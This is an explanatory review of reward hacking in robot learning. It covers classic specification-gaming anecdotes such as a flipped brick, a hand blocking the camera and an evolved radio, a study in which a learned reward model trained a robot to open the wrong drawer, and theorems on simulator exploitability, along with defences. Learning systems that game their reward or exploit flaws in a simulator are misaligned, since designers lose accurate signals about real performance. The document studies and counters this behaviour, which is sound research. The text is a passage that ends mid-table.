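Suppose that one random attempt in 10,000 earns a reward it doesn't deserve. An engineer who watches 100 attempts has about a 1% chance of seeing one. But in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) used up to about 67,000 attempts to train a simulated robot arm. That many attempts would produce the undeserved reward about seven times by chance alone. Each time, the algorithm could make the policy more likely to repeat the behaviour that earned it, and by the end of training the robot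 might do so on every attempt.

Training can exploit three kinds of gap:

- **Objective:** the reward leaves out part of what the designers want, so a useless behaviour can earn it.
- **Measurement:** the designers have the right goal, but the sensor, person or network that judges success can be wrong.
- **Physics:** the world in which training takes place allows something that won't work where the machine has to operate.

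### Flipped bricks and falling towers

Popov and colleagues wanted a robot arm to stack one Lego Duplo brick on another. When they rewarded only the finished stack, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never stack two bricks. They therefore rewarded partial progress too, giving 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for the stack. They inferred a grasp from the brick's height, since a brick well above the table must be in the gripper.

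In one version of a brick-stacking task, researchers rewarded a robot arm for raising a brick but measured the height from the wrong point, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as the brick's bottom face. Turning a brick upside down raises that face, so the arm flipped the brick instead of stacking it. The policy received the brick's orientation as an input, but the reward did not depend on it.

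In another version, the arm grasped the brick and never stacked it. Stacking would have ended the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking began. Popov and colleagues eventually found a combination of partial rewards that worked. They also found that they could avoid partial rewards altogether by starting each attempt at a random point along a successful run, so that the arm was often close to finishing. A reward for the finished stack was then enough, and the arm learned the task in a tenth of the time.

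Changing a score to close one loophole can open another. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy the best designs with random changes. One of them, Peter Krcah, tried to evolve simulated creatures that jump. He first scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever of a creature's blocks had started lowest. The result was a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air. Its score was nearly ten times higher than before, and Krcah discovered why only when he watched it.

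### A hand in front of the camera

People can judge many behaviours that they can't easily define. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a person repeatedly chose the better of two short video clips, and the algorithm trained a reward model to predict those choices. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

The same method failed on a grasping task. The robot placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The goal was correct, but the video gave the evaluators too little information about depth. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues, without changing the goal.

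### Free energy and borrowed radio waves

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures made of blocks that could swim. According to Lehman and colleagues, some swam at impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. The simulator used Euler's method, which advances time in short steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step.

A simulated weight on a spring shows why fast twitching adds energy. At every step, Euler's method multiplies the weight's energy by 1 + (ωΔt)², where ω is the angular frequency of the swing and Δt is the length of the step. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the energy takes over a minute to double at 1 radian per second, but only 0.7 seconds at 10 radians per second. The error was easy to overlook because it is negligible for ordinary movements, but evolution favoured the movements that made it large.

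In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The score penalised large forces on the aircraft and pilot. The algorithm almost immediately found solutions that looked nearly perfect. These solutions produced forces so large that the computer's number format overflowed and stored them as zero, so the simulator recorded a gentle landing. Those forces might have torn a real aircraft apart. Policies can also exploit errors in simulators that are themselves trained networks.

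Training on real hardware avoids simulator bugs, but not physical effects that the task specification leaves out. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, from ten transistors. Steady oscillation hardly ever arises by chance, so Layzell also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get evolution started.

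Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. Some other circuits that scored well were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers rather than oscillating steadily. The signals were stable enough during the two milliseconds of each measurement to earn a high score. Tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. Some of the successful oscillators also depended on the laboratory, and stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

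The objective had a gap because it rewarded noise, but this could produce a radio only because the room contained radio waves. A simulation would have contained none, because nobody would have thought to include them. Bird and Layzell therefore argue that an algorithm can discover a new kind of sensor only in a physical environment, where the experimenter hasn't decided in advance what the circuit can detect.

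### When the unintended solution is useful

Other surprises in the collection were also valuable. One team wanted a library of gaits for a six-legged robot so that it could keep walking after damage. They asked an algorithm for the fastest gait for every combination of foot use, and assumed that the robot could not walk with no feet on the ground. The simulated robot turned onto its back and walked on its elbows. In another experiment, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that the arm could only push a box. The algorithm found a way to hit the box so that the box forced the gripper's fingers apart and became wedged between them.

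Exploits can also reveal faults in the simulator. Sims found and corrected his integration error because of the twitching swimmers, and Feldt's experience led to research on using evolution to test software. These benefits depend on someone noticing the exploit before the machine goes into service.

Krakovna and colleagues place useful and harmful surprises on one spectrum and say there is no objective way to separate them. The algorithm does the same thing in both cases, so someone has to judge whether the result serves the purpose. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and published a selection of the 90 they received, so their anecdotes cannot be used to estimate how often training goes wrong.

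### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

In most of the early cases, anyone who looked closely at the behaviour could see the problem. Training a modern robot can involve thousands of attempts, too many for people to watch, so engineers increasingly use reward models that score each attempt from camera images and a written instruction. They usually check that the reward model scores successes higher than failures, and that the robot succeeds more often as training proceeds. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that both checks can pass while the robot increasingly acts on the wrong object.

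In the main task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open. If the robot failed the task but pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out, the researchers counted a wrong-object failure. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby.

The robot used a diffusion policy, a neural network that starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a short sequence of movements. The researchers first trained it on demonstrations, then improved it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward, over 5,040 attempts per run. The reward came from Robometer, a published reward model that estimated the probability of success from eight images of each attempt.

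As a control, the researchers repeated the training with the same starting policy, algorithm and number of attempts, but took the reward from the simulator's exact record of how far the middle drawer had opened. They also tried a second reward model, RoboReward-8B. They classified all outcomes from the simulator's record, so a reward model's mistakes could not affect the classification.

They then ran policies trained in the simulator, without further training, on a real robot arm with a matching cabinet. Each figure for the real arm comes from 120 trials.

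| Reward used in training | Success in simulation | Wrong drawer in simulation | Success on the real arm | Wrong drawer on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | No trials | No trials |
| Exact drawer position | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

With Robometer as the reward, success in simulation rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures rose by 10.9. With the exact drawer position as the reward, success rose at least as much, but wrong-object failures barely changed. This control rules out the task, the starting policy and the algorithm as explanations, leaving the reward. The researchers later added three more runs with each reward. Over all eight, wrong-object failures were 8.3 points higher with Robometer than with the control, with a 95%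 interval of about 5 to 12 points.

On the real arm, the difference was 14.2 points, with a wide interval of about 4 to 25. The increase in success there was too small to distinguish from chance, so the physical trials are better evidence of the harm than of the improvement.

Even the control reward did not penalise the robot for opening both drawers, an outcome that counts as a success. The share of all attempts in which the upper drawer opened rose by about 5 percentage points under the control reward, compared with almost 16 under Robometer.

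### Why both checks passed

A common measure of a reward model's accuracy is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Robometer on the starting policy's attempts, this probability was 0.850, but it fell to 0.539 when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-object failures.

The overall figure is a weighted average. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer. In most of the other 352, the robot accomplished little, and Robometer ranked successes above them with a probability of 0.914. The calculation is therefore

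(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Robometer's overall figure would still have been 0.76 if it had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, because easy comparisons outnumber these difficult ones.

The difficult comparisons depend on which drawer the robot opened, but that had little effect on Robometer's scores. The researchers rescored old recordings with different instructions to test this. With "pick up the cup", every score fell almost to zero, so the type of task did affect the scores. With an instruction to open the top drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one.

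The rising success rate was also misleading because it didn't distinguish between kinds of failure, and one kind was replacing another. In a second study, with a different starting policy and cabinet position, the researchers tracked individual attempts by running each starting condition before and after training. Of the attempts that achieved little before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 changed the other way.

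Some definitions of reward hacking would not cover this case either. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) defines it as a change in policy that raises the training reward but lowers the reward the designers intended. If the designers care only about how often the middle drawer opens, the Robometer policy is an improvement and so does not count. It is worse than the starting policy only if a wrong-object failure does at least 94% as much harm as a success does good (10.2 divided by 10.9). That might be true for a robot fetching medicines, but probably not for one fetching socks.

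### How training multiplies a failure

An idealised version of training explains why a failure can grow alongside success. Let qᵢ be the share of attempts that end in outcome i before training, pᵢ the share afterwards, and rᵢ the outcome's score. Training chooses the new shares to maximise

Σ pᵢrᵢ − β Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The first sum is the average score. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from where it started. The temperature β sets the penalty for moving, so a lower temperature means stronger optimisation.

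The shares must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one outcome to another can't improve the total, so rᵢ − β ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) must have the same value for every outcome. Solving for pᵢ gives

pᵢ = qᵢ e^(rᵢ/β) / Z, where Z = Σ qⱼ e^(rⱼ/β)

Training therefore multiplies each starting share by an exponential of its score, then divides by Z so that the shares add up to 1. The following illustration uses round numbers close to those of the drawer task and a temperature of 0.5:

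| Outcome | Starting share | Score | e^(score/0.5) | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.70 | 4.06 | 31% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.65 | 3.67 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 46% |

Z is 2.23, so an outcome becomes more common if its multiplier is above 2.23, which here means a score above 0.40. Wrong-object failures become more common even though they score lower than successes, because a large group of attempts scores much lower than both. When optimisation is weak, the threshold is the average score, which is 0.35 in this example.

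The formula assumes that training only changes how often existing behaviours occur, but real training can also create new ones. When Luo and colleagues applied it to the actual scores, it predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over the eight runs, success rose by 10.0 points and wrong-object failures by 10.2, so the formula got the direction of both changes right but underestimated the increase in failures.

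Stronger optimisation can produce a more familiar failure. In a restricted version of the experiment, the algorithm could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences for the diffusion policy. It settled on the highest-scoring sequences, which mostly led to the wrong drawer. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4, a drop that would have alerted the engineers.

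The stacking task was a stricter test because the researchers made their predictions before training. The starting policy tended to choose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed with stacking the target. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks of the cube in the second position. With a near-red decoy there, it scored decoy stacks at 0.67 on average and target stacks at 0.55. The researchers predicted that decoy stacks would increase, and they rose from 20% to 69%. With the cubes swapped, the researchers predicted no increase, and decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero.

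This suggests that engineers can check for failures before training by running the starting policy, labelling the outcomes, and seeing whether the reward model scores a harmful outcome above the outcomes it competes with. The check takes at most 512 attempts, about a tenth of a training run. The researchers' predictions were right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of them in advance. But the check covers only failures that someone has thought to label. It also requires engineers to judge which outcomes compete, and that judgement was different for drawers and cubes.

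### Putting the other drawer back

If wrong-object failures become more common because they score highly, lowering their scores should stop the increase. In the illustration, giving them the same score as other failures, 0.20, reduces their share to 11% and raises the success rate to 36%.

Luo and colleagues did this by editing the images. After each attempt in the simulator, they returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position, rendered the eight images again and scored them with the same Robometer. If the robot had opened the upper drawer, the new images showed it beside a drawer that hadn't moved. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the average for all attempts, while the average for successes hardly changed.

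Training on the edited images raised success on the drawer task to 31.3% and left wrong-object failures at 16.0%, almost the same as with the exact drawer position. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, the rate of decoy stacks fell from 20% to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the new policies succeeded about as often as the original Robometer policies but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, down from 24.2%.

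Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, producing the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the benefit came from the reset. The second used a simpler rule that gave no reward if any other object had moved by more than a millimetre. Almost every successful attempt had nudged another drawer, so the rule withheld reward from successes too, and they fell from 88 to 25 out of 512.

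The repair keeps wrong-object failures from increasing, but it did not eliminate those the drawer policy already made. It also requires a simulator that can copy and edit a scene, so it can't be used directly when a robot trains in the physical world. It removes only the reward for moving objects that the instruction doesn't mention, so a hand that hides the right object from the camera would still look like a successful grasp. Some tasks require the robot to move other things out of the way, and putting those back could produce an impossible scene. The evidence covers two tasks, with three training runs for the repair on each.

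Opryshko and colleagues propose a defence that filters the learner's experience instead of editing images. For each suspicious new piece of experience, their method trains two temporary copies of the policy, one with that experience and one without it. It discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower on the learner's current estimate of reward. The researchers tested the method on three simulated robots with added false bonuses, such as one for driving a sensor beyond its range. It performed about as well as training on the true reward.

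This defence needs initial data without reward hacking to learn the value of normal progress. The drawer policy would not have provided such data, because it opened the wrong drawer in 14% of its attempts before any reinforcement learning, and Robometer already gave those attempts high scores. Someone would first have had to find and remove them.

### How little is known about other reward models

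Few researchers have looked for this kind of failure in robots. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers, its term for anything that scores a robot's behaviour, from human judges to formal rules and reward models. It describes the question of how far a robot can be optimised against a learned verifier as "largely undeveloped". Developers report on the robustness of their own reward models, and there is no shared benchmark for comparing those models.

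The survey explains why ordinary accuracy figures can't fill this gap. When engineers use a verifier to select recordings or compare finished robots, none of these were chosen to exploit its mistakes, so occasional errors tend to average out. If the verifier supplies the training reward, however, the algorithm searches for high scores and can find even a rare mistake. Every accuracy figure and training result that Wan and colleagues collected came from behaviour not selected to fool the verifier. Their literature search ended in July 2026, and the drawer and stacking experiments have since supplied some of the missing evidence.

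One proposed way to measure how much of a robot's improvement is real is to score the robot before and after training with a panel of verifiers not used in training. The panel's gain divided by the training verifier's gain is 1 if all of the improvement appears in the panel's scores and 0 if none does.

The panel must not share the training verifier's mistakes. RoboReward-8B would have been a poor choice for checking Robometer. It gave successes and wrong-object failures the same average score, 0.95, so it would have counted much of the increase in wrong-object failures as progress. Having a person watch a sample of the videos, or measuring each drawer directly, would have revealed the increase.

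## Can an accurate simulator still mislead the policy trained in it?

The robot that opened the wrong drawer had a faulty reward. A policy with the right reward can also fail because its simulator wrongly predicts what its actions will do. A more accurate simulator often helps, but training depends on which of two policies scores higher, and a simulator can get nearly every prediction almost right and still rank the worse policy above the better one.

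### Physics simulators and learned simulators

A physics simulator uses equations to calculate the forces on a robot's parts from their positions and speeds. It then calculates the positions and speeds a few milliseconds later, and repeats. Engineers supply parameters such as mass and friction. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists many effects that such simulators usually omit, including limbs that bend under load and batteries whose voltage drops when the motors work hard.

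A learned simulator replaces the equations with a neural network. Engineers record a robot's movements and the commands that produced them, then train the network to predict the next state from the recent ones. Nobody has to write down the physics, which is useful for materials such as gravel or a T-shirt being folded, two examples from *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026). Policies trained in learned simulators can work on real robots. *Robotic World Model* (2025) trained walking policies this way and ran them on the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1.

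Both kinds of simulator use each prediction as the starting point for the next, so errors carry over. Suppose every step adds a new error of 1 millimetre and multiplies the existing error by a factor g. After n steps, the total error in millimetres is

(gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1)

If g is 1.03, the simulator amplifies its errors, and the total error after 100 steps is about 61 centimetres. If g is 0.97, the simulator damps its errors, and the total levels off at about 3 centimetres. The two simulators are equally accurate one step ahead.

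Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, measured this effect in simulators of the ANYmal D. Networks trained to predict a single step had 14% less error one step ahead than networks trained to predict eight steps from their own outputs, but 2.6 times as much after 100 steps, or two seconds of walking. Each second, small errors almost doubled in the one-step networks and shrank by about a third in the eight-step networks. The eight-step networks learned to correct their own slightly wrong predictions because they received them as inputs during training.

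### Small errors and reversed rankings

Even a simulator that keeps its errors small can favour the wrong policy. Let J_sim(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect in the simulator, and J_real(π) the total it can expect in reality. In these symbols, the simulator is exploitable in the sense of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* if some two policies, π and π′, satisfy

J_sim(π) > J_sim(π′) and J_real(π) < J_real(π′)

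The definition adapts one by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They kept the environment fixed and compared the true reward with a proxy for it. The proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward.

The newer paper's main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains at least one policy and every small adjustment to that policy's action probabilities. On such a set, two simulators are exploitable relative to each other if they rank the policies differently and neither gives every policy the same score. The theorem also holds if reality replaces one of the simulators.

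Two rankings can differ without reversing any pair, so this result is not true by definition. A crude simulator might give two policies equal scores when one is better. If it made only mistakes of that kind, it would fail to distinguish between some policies but would never rank the worse one higher. The theorem shows that a simulator that misses some distinctions must also rank some pairs in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues had found the same for rewards, where leaving out terms or ignoring fine distinctions might seem safe.

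Suppose, for example, that a robot's only adjustable setting is its speed, and that its real score is highest at 1.0 metres per second and its simulated score at 1.2. Up to 1.0, going faster improves both scores. Between 1.0 and 1.2, going faster improves the simulated score and lowers the real one, so any two speeds in that range form a reversed pair.

A policy usually has many settings. The gradient of a score is the direction in which small changes to these settings raise the score fastest. The proof compares the simulated and real gradients at each policy:

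1. If the gradients point in different directions, some change to the policy raises the simulated score and lowers the real one. A small step along that direction and a small step back from the starting point give two policies in reversed order.
2. If the gradients point the same way at every policy in a small region, the two rankings are identical everywhere. This holds because each score is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement in one region extends to all the others.

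If the gradients of the simulated and real scores differ by 10°, one direction in 36 raises the simulated score while lowering the real one. The theorem also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best, so discarding the bad policies does not help.

The theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists, but training may not find one. Training follows the simulated gradient, and a small step along it also improves real performance if the simulated and real gradients are less than 90° apart. In the speed example, training does harm only after the robot passes 1.0 metres per second, and the harm may be negligible.

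### The safe horizon

To separate serious reversals from trivial ones, the paper adds a tolerance, ε. A simulator is ε-exploitable if it prefers one policy by more than ε while reality prefers the other by more than ε. This cannot happen as long as

1/(1 − γ) ≤ H(ε, δ), where H(ε, δ) = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2

The symbols have these meanings:

- γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times its full value.
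- 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to the total. With γ at 0.99 it is 100.
- δ is the model error. For each state and action, it compares the probabilities that the simulator and reality give to any set of next states, and it takes the largest difference.
- ε is the tolerance, in units of reward, where each step earns between 0 and 1.
- H is the safe horizon, the longest effective horizon for which the guarantee holds.

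With a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A model error δ of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. Planning about ten times further ahead therefore requires a simulator a hundred times more accurate. The ANYmal's policy acts 50 times a second, so 101 steps are only about two seconds of walking.

The paper's worst case shows why the horizon matters so much. A robot with two possible gaits earns 1 for every step it stays on its feet and nothing after a fall. In the simulator, the first gait is safe and the second has a 1% chance of a fall at each step, but in reality the first is the risky one and the second is safe. With an effective horizon of 11, the safe gait scores 11 and the risky one 10, so the simulator overestimates the first gait by 1 and underestimates the second by 1. With a horizon of 101, the scores are 101 and 50.5. The error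 in each prediction is still 1%, but a robot that uses the gait that scored best in the simulator now loses half the total reward.

These results cover only finite numbers of states and actions, whereas joint angles and speeds vary continuously. The bound describes the worst case, and typical cases can be much milder. In one of the paper's small examples, the largest reversal was 0.66 when the bound allowed 8.79. δ also doesn't measure how close a wrong prediction is to the truth. If a simulator always puts a foot one millimetre from where it really lands, and counts the two positions as different states, δ is 1. At a tolerance of 1, the formula then allows only two steps, although the simulator may be excellent for most purposes.

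Engineers can also compare the rankings directly. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which they calculate by scoring several policies both in simulation and on the real robot. A value near 1 suggests that progress in the simulator carries over. But the coefficient covers only the policies tested, and further training produces new ones.

### A recording without a fall

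Singh's audit of the ANYmal simulator shows what exploitation can look like. *Robotic World Model* had released one trained simulator and a 10,000-row file recording 200 seconds of simulated trotting on flat ground, during which the robot never fell. Singh rebuilt the network, checked that it matched the released code exactly, and trained new simulators on most of the recording. To test policies trained in these simulators, Singh built a separate physics model of the robot, in which *Robotic World Model*'s own walking policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes.

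Policies trained in three of the rebuilt simulators fell in all 80 physics episodes. Inside their simulators, the same policies had fallen in at most 0.2% of episodes and earned between 3.79 and 5.13 units of reward. A policy trained in the released simulator earned 2.07 in simulation but fell in 10% of its physics episodes. These scores come from different simulators, so the policies don't form reversed pairs in the strict sense, but anyone who chose among them by simulated score would have chosen one that fell in every physics episode.

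The network's training data contained no falls, so it could not learn what leads to one. When Singh gave the rebuilt simulators the true history of a robot about to fall, they predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. The failing policies' simulated states and commands were also about seven times as far from the training data as those of the creators' policy. The simulators were accurate on recordings of good walking, but training had led the policies to behaviour that those recordings did not cover.

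To improve the released simulator, Singh then fine-tuned 18 copies of it briefly on data from the physics model. All 18 predicted the physics model better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead. Singh trained two or three policies in each copy. In 13 of the copies, most policies scored close to or below the score of a robot standing still, which Singh counted as a failure of the copy.

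| Size of each training update | Number of updates | Copies tested | Copies that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Original | 20 or 80 | 8 | 8 |
| One tenth | 80 | 2 | 0 |
| One tenth | 160 or 320 | 4 | 4 |

Only two of the copies were also better 100 steps ahead, the length of the policies' training runs, so errors that grow over a run may explain some of the failures. They are probably not the whole explanation, because another simulator, which Singh trained from scratch on 6 million steps, predicted better than the released one at 1, 8 and 100 steps and still misrepresented walking. The creators' policy fell in 39% of episodes in this simulator and in none in the released one.

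Singh does not claim to know why better prediction went with worse policies. Running the creators' policy inside each simulator was the best test for ranking the released version and its 18 copies, but it may only measure how far a copy has moved from the original. The audit covers one robot with one gait. It uses simulated data and a physics model that Singh built by hand, and it includes no hardware trials. Singh's policies also had little training, and even the best ones fell often. The results show that short-range accuracy can be a poor guide, but not how often this happens.

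An inaccurate simulator can also train a policy that works well in the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap between a simulator and the world from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well one policy does in each. Only the performance gap has to be small. They cite work in which a model that was most accurate near high-scoring behaviour produced better control than one that was equally accurate everywhere.

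### Varying the simulator

Domain randomisation trains a policy in many versions of a simulator, so that it is less likely to exploit any one of them. Engineers draw parameters such as mass, friction and delay at random from chosen ranges, and the policy has to do well on average across all the versions. A trick that works at only one value of friction no longer earns a high average reward. Engineers also no longer need to measure friction exactly.

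The choice of training range involves a trade-off, which *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured on a simulated two-legged robot that weighed 19 kilograms and carried a 15-kilogram load. A policy trained with loads of up to 3 kilograms completed about 3% of its test segments. A policy trained with loads of up to 20 kilograms and a very wide range of friction stayed up by walking on its knees, which counted as a failure. A third policy, also trained on the wide range, had an extra network that estimated the current conditions from the robot's recent movements. It completed 70% of its segments because it could adjust its gait to the load instead of using one cautious gait for everything.

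Randomising a simulator's known parameters does not add effects that its equations leave out, because every version uses the same equations. In the simulator whose infrequent collision checks let a robot drive through a thin wall, engineers could vary the robot's mass, the friction and the motor strength over wide ranges, and the robot could still pass through the wall in many versions. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes the same point about unmodelled contact effects and concludes that engineers must test transfer to the real world directly.

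Randomisation can still help with a missing feature if the feature acts like a parameter that the engineers did vary. A weak battery, for example, resembles a weak motor. Similarly, a drone trained with thrust errors of up to 10% in either direction has practised correcting errors as large as the 7% that ground effect causes one rotor radius above the ground, even if its simulator leaves ground effect out. The resemblance may be incomplete, since ground effect changes during a landing, while a simulator may keep the thrust error constant for a whole flight. Some missing features resemble none of the parameters that engineers usually vary. Varying mass or thrust does not prepare a drone for a heading error of 180°, which reverses the effect of its sideways commands.

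*World Models* (2026) describes a proof that policies trained in randomised simulators can transfer to reality under mild conditions, one of which is that the training versions cover reality well enough. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) recounts a 2018 project in which randomisation alone did not get a four-legged robot to walk. The researchers first had to improve their model of its motors, and then randomised what remained uncertain.

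A policy operating near a safety limit may be unsafe even if the randomised simulators cover real conditions well. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs a case in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality, yet the trained policy is unsafe because the more rewarding action stays within the limit in the simulators and slightly exceeds it in reality. Randomisation doesn't train the policy to keep a safety margin, because it rewards average performance.

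### Keeping the policy where the simulator is reliable

Pessimistic training lowers the reward wherever the simulator's predictions are doubtful. Engineers train several networks, or several output layers on one shared network, to make the same prediction. If σ is the spread between their answers, the policy receives

reward − βσ

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that the networks agree where they had plenty of data and disagree elsewhere, so a policy that strays into unfamiliar states loses reward.

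Another defence is to keep the simulated runs short and start each one from a recorded state, which gives errors less time to grow. The cost is that a short run may end before the consequences of an action appear. Dai and colleagues varied both the penalty and the run length in simulation, with 500 test runs for each setting:

| Setting | Success with heavy load | Success on slippery ground |
|---|---|---|
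| Moderate penalty, runs of 100 steps | 97.0% | 93.6% |
| No penalty, 100 steps | 94.4% | 77.6% |
| Penalty ten times as strong, 100 steps | 83.4% | 60.4% |
| Moderate penalty, 10 steps | 91.2% | 86.6% |
| Moderate penalty, 1,000 steps | 71.4% | 12.6% |

Errors that build up over a run would explain the collapse at 1,000 steps. Short horizons also seem to have prevented exploitation in *Dream-MPC* (2026), where a controller for a simulated two-link pendulum planned only a few steps ahead and replanned at every step. Its predicted rewards were close to those it received.

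A penalty works only if the spread reflects the real error. Singh found that in the released ANYmal simulator, the spread ranked errors roughly correctly but greatly understated their size. If the spread had been accurate, about 68% of outcomes would have fallen within one standard deviation of the prediction, but after 100 steps only 4.6% did. A larger β could correct a spread that was too small by a constant factor, but the factor grew from 6.6 after one step to 31 after 100.

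Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong prediction. If the data contains no falls, they may all predict that the robot will stay on its feet. When Singh added five output layers to a rebuilt simulator, one of the resulting policies stood still and another fell in every physics episode. In the simulator trained on 6 million steps, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each simulated episode almost immediately. The average episode shrank from 228 steps to 1.

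### Adding data from the real robot

Real data can include effects that no one thought to put in the simulator's equations. Engineers may use such data to estimate a physics simulator's parameters, which is called system identification. But like randomisation, this method can adjust only parameters that the simulator already has. It can also produce wrong estimates, because different parameter values may explain the same movements. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a block that resists a push may be heavy or on a rough table. In one of the simulated tests by Dai and colleagues, system identification estimated a friction coefficient of 0.89 when the true value was 0.25, and the resulting policy failed every time.

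A more flexible approach is to train a network on the difference between the simulator's predictions and the robot's actual movements, then add its output as a correction. Dai and colleagues went further and adapted a complete learned simulator:

1. They trained a walking policy and a learned simulator together in ordinary simulation, with a narrow range of loads and friction.
2. They ran 20 different policies on the real robot for about 30 minutes in the new conditions.
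3. They adjusted the learned simulator to match these recordings.
4. They continued training the policy inside the adjusted simulator, with no further use of the robot.

The policy trained only with narrow randomisation had failed every real trial, both with the 15-kilogram load and on a plastic sheet coated with oil. After adaptation, the robot succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on the oil. This is a large improvement, but the success rates are uncertain with so few trials, and even five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate of about 50%. The physical trials did not include the wide-range policies, so the comparison with those rests on simulation. The engineers also knew about the load and the oil in advance, because they had to collect half an hour of data in each condition.

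The variety of the data mattered as well as the amount. In a separate simulated test, Dai and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed and varied the number of policies that produced it. The final score rose from 0.15 with one policy to 0.90 with 320, on a scale where 1 is roughly the best possible. Much like the ANYmal simulators that had no record of a fall, the simulator trained on data from one policy had predicted steady walking for another policy when that policy actually collapsed at once.

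Amigo and colleagues trained a humanoid robot's policy in a learned simulator to lift a box by its handle. In some simulated runs the box jumped into the robot's hand, and in others the hand pulled the box closer without touching it. To correct these errors, the researchers ran the policies that exploited them on the real robot, where the tricks failed, and added the recordings to the simulator's training data. After seven rounds and 4.4 hours of such recordings, the simulator no longer produced these effects in the examples they show. The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts, while a policy that imitated human demonstrations succeeded in 7.

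This method needs a robot that can fail safely, because the researchers run policies that they expect to fail. A humanoid that misses a box does little damage, but few engineers would test a car on the road if its policy might rely on driving through walls. Dai and colleagues ran only policies that kept their robot controllable, and they name safer data collection as the next problem to solve.

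## How can missing features be found before deployment?

If engineers think to test a real robot with a heavy load or on an oily floor, they can use the recordings to correct the simulator. Features that nobody has thought of are harder to find. Engineers can't check everything, so it helps to know where false assumptions tend to occur.

### Where assumptions hide

Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on controlling, verifying and monitoring machines that combine software with physical parts, and labelled each one with one or more subjects. Modelling assumptions, which concern how researchers simplify a system and how well the simplified model fits it, account for 53.8% of the labels. Sensing and perception together account for 8.5%. Perception makes up a smaller share of the labels for assumptions behind safety guarantees than for those behind performance guarantees.

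Safety may depend on sensors more often than this suggests, because Li and colleagues conclude that many analyses assume accurate sensing without saying so. They contrast these with a paper that states precisely that at most k measurements may go missing in every run of m, which an engineer can test on a real sensor. The survey counts implicit assumptions as well as explicit ones, but only where the coders could tie them to a passage in the paper.

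Finished software gives a more direct view. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashes if a client's request arrives in pieces |
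| Verification tools | 3 | A tool can accept an incorrect program |
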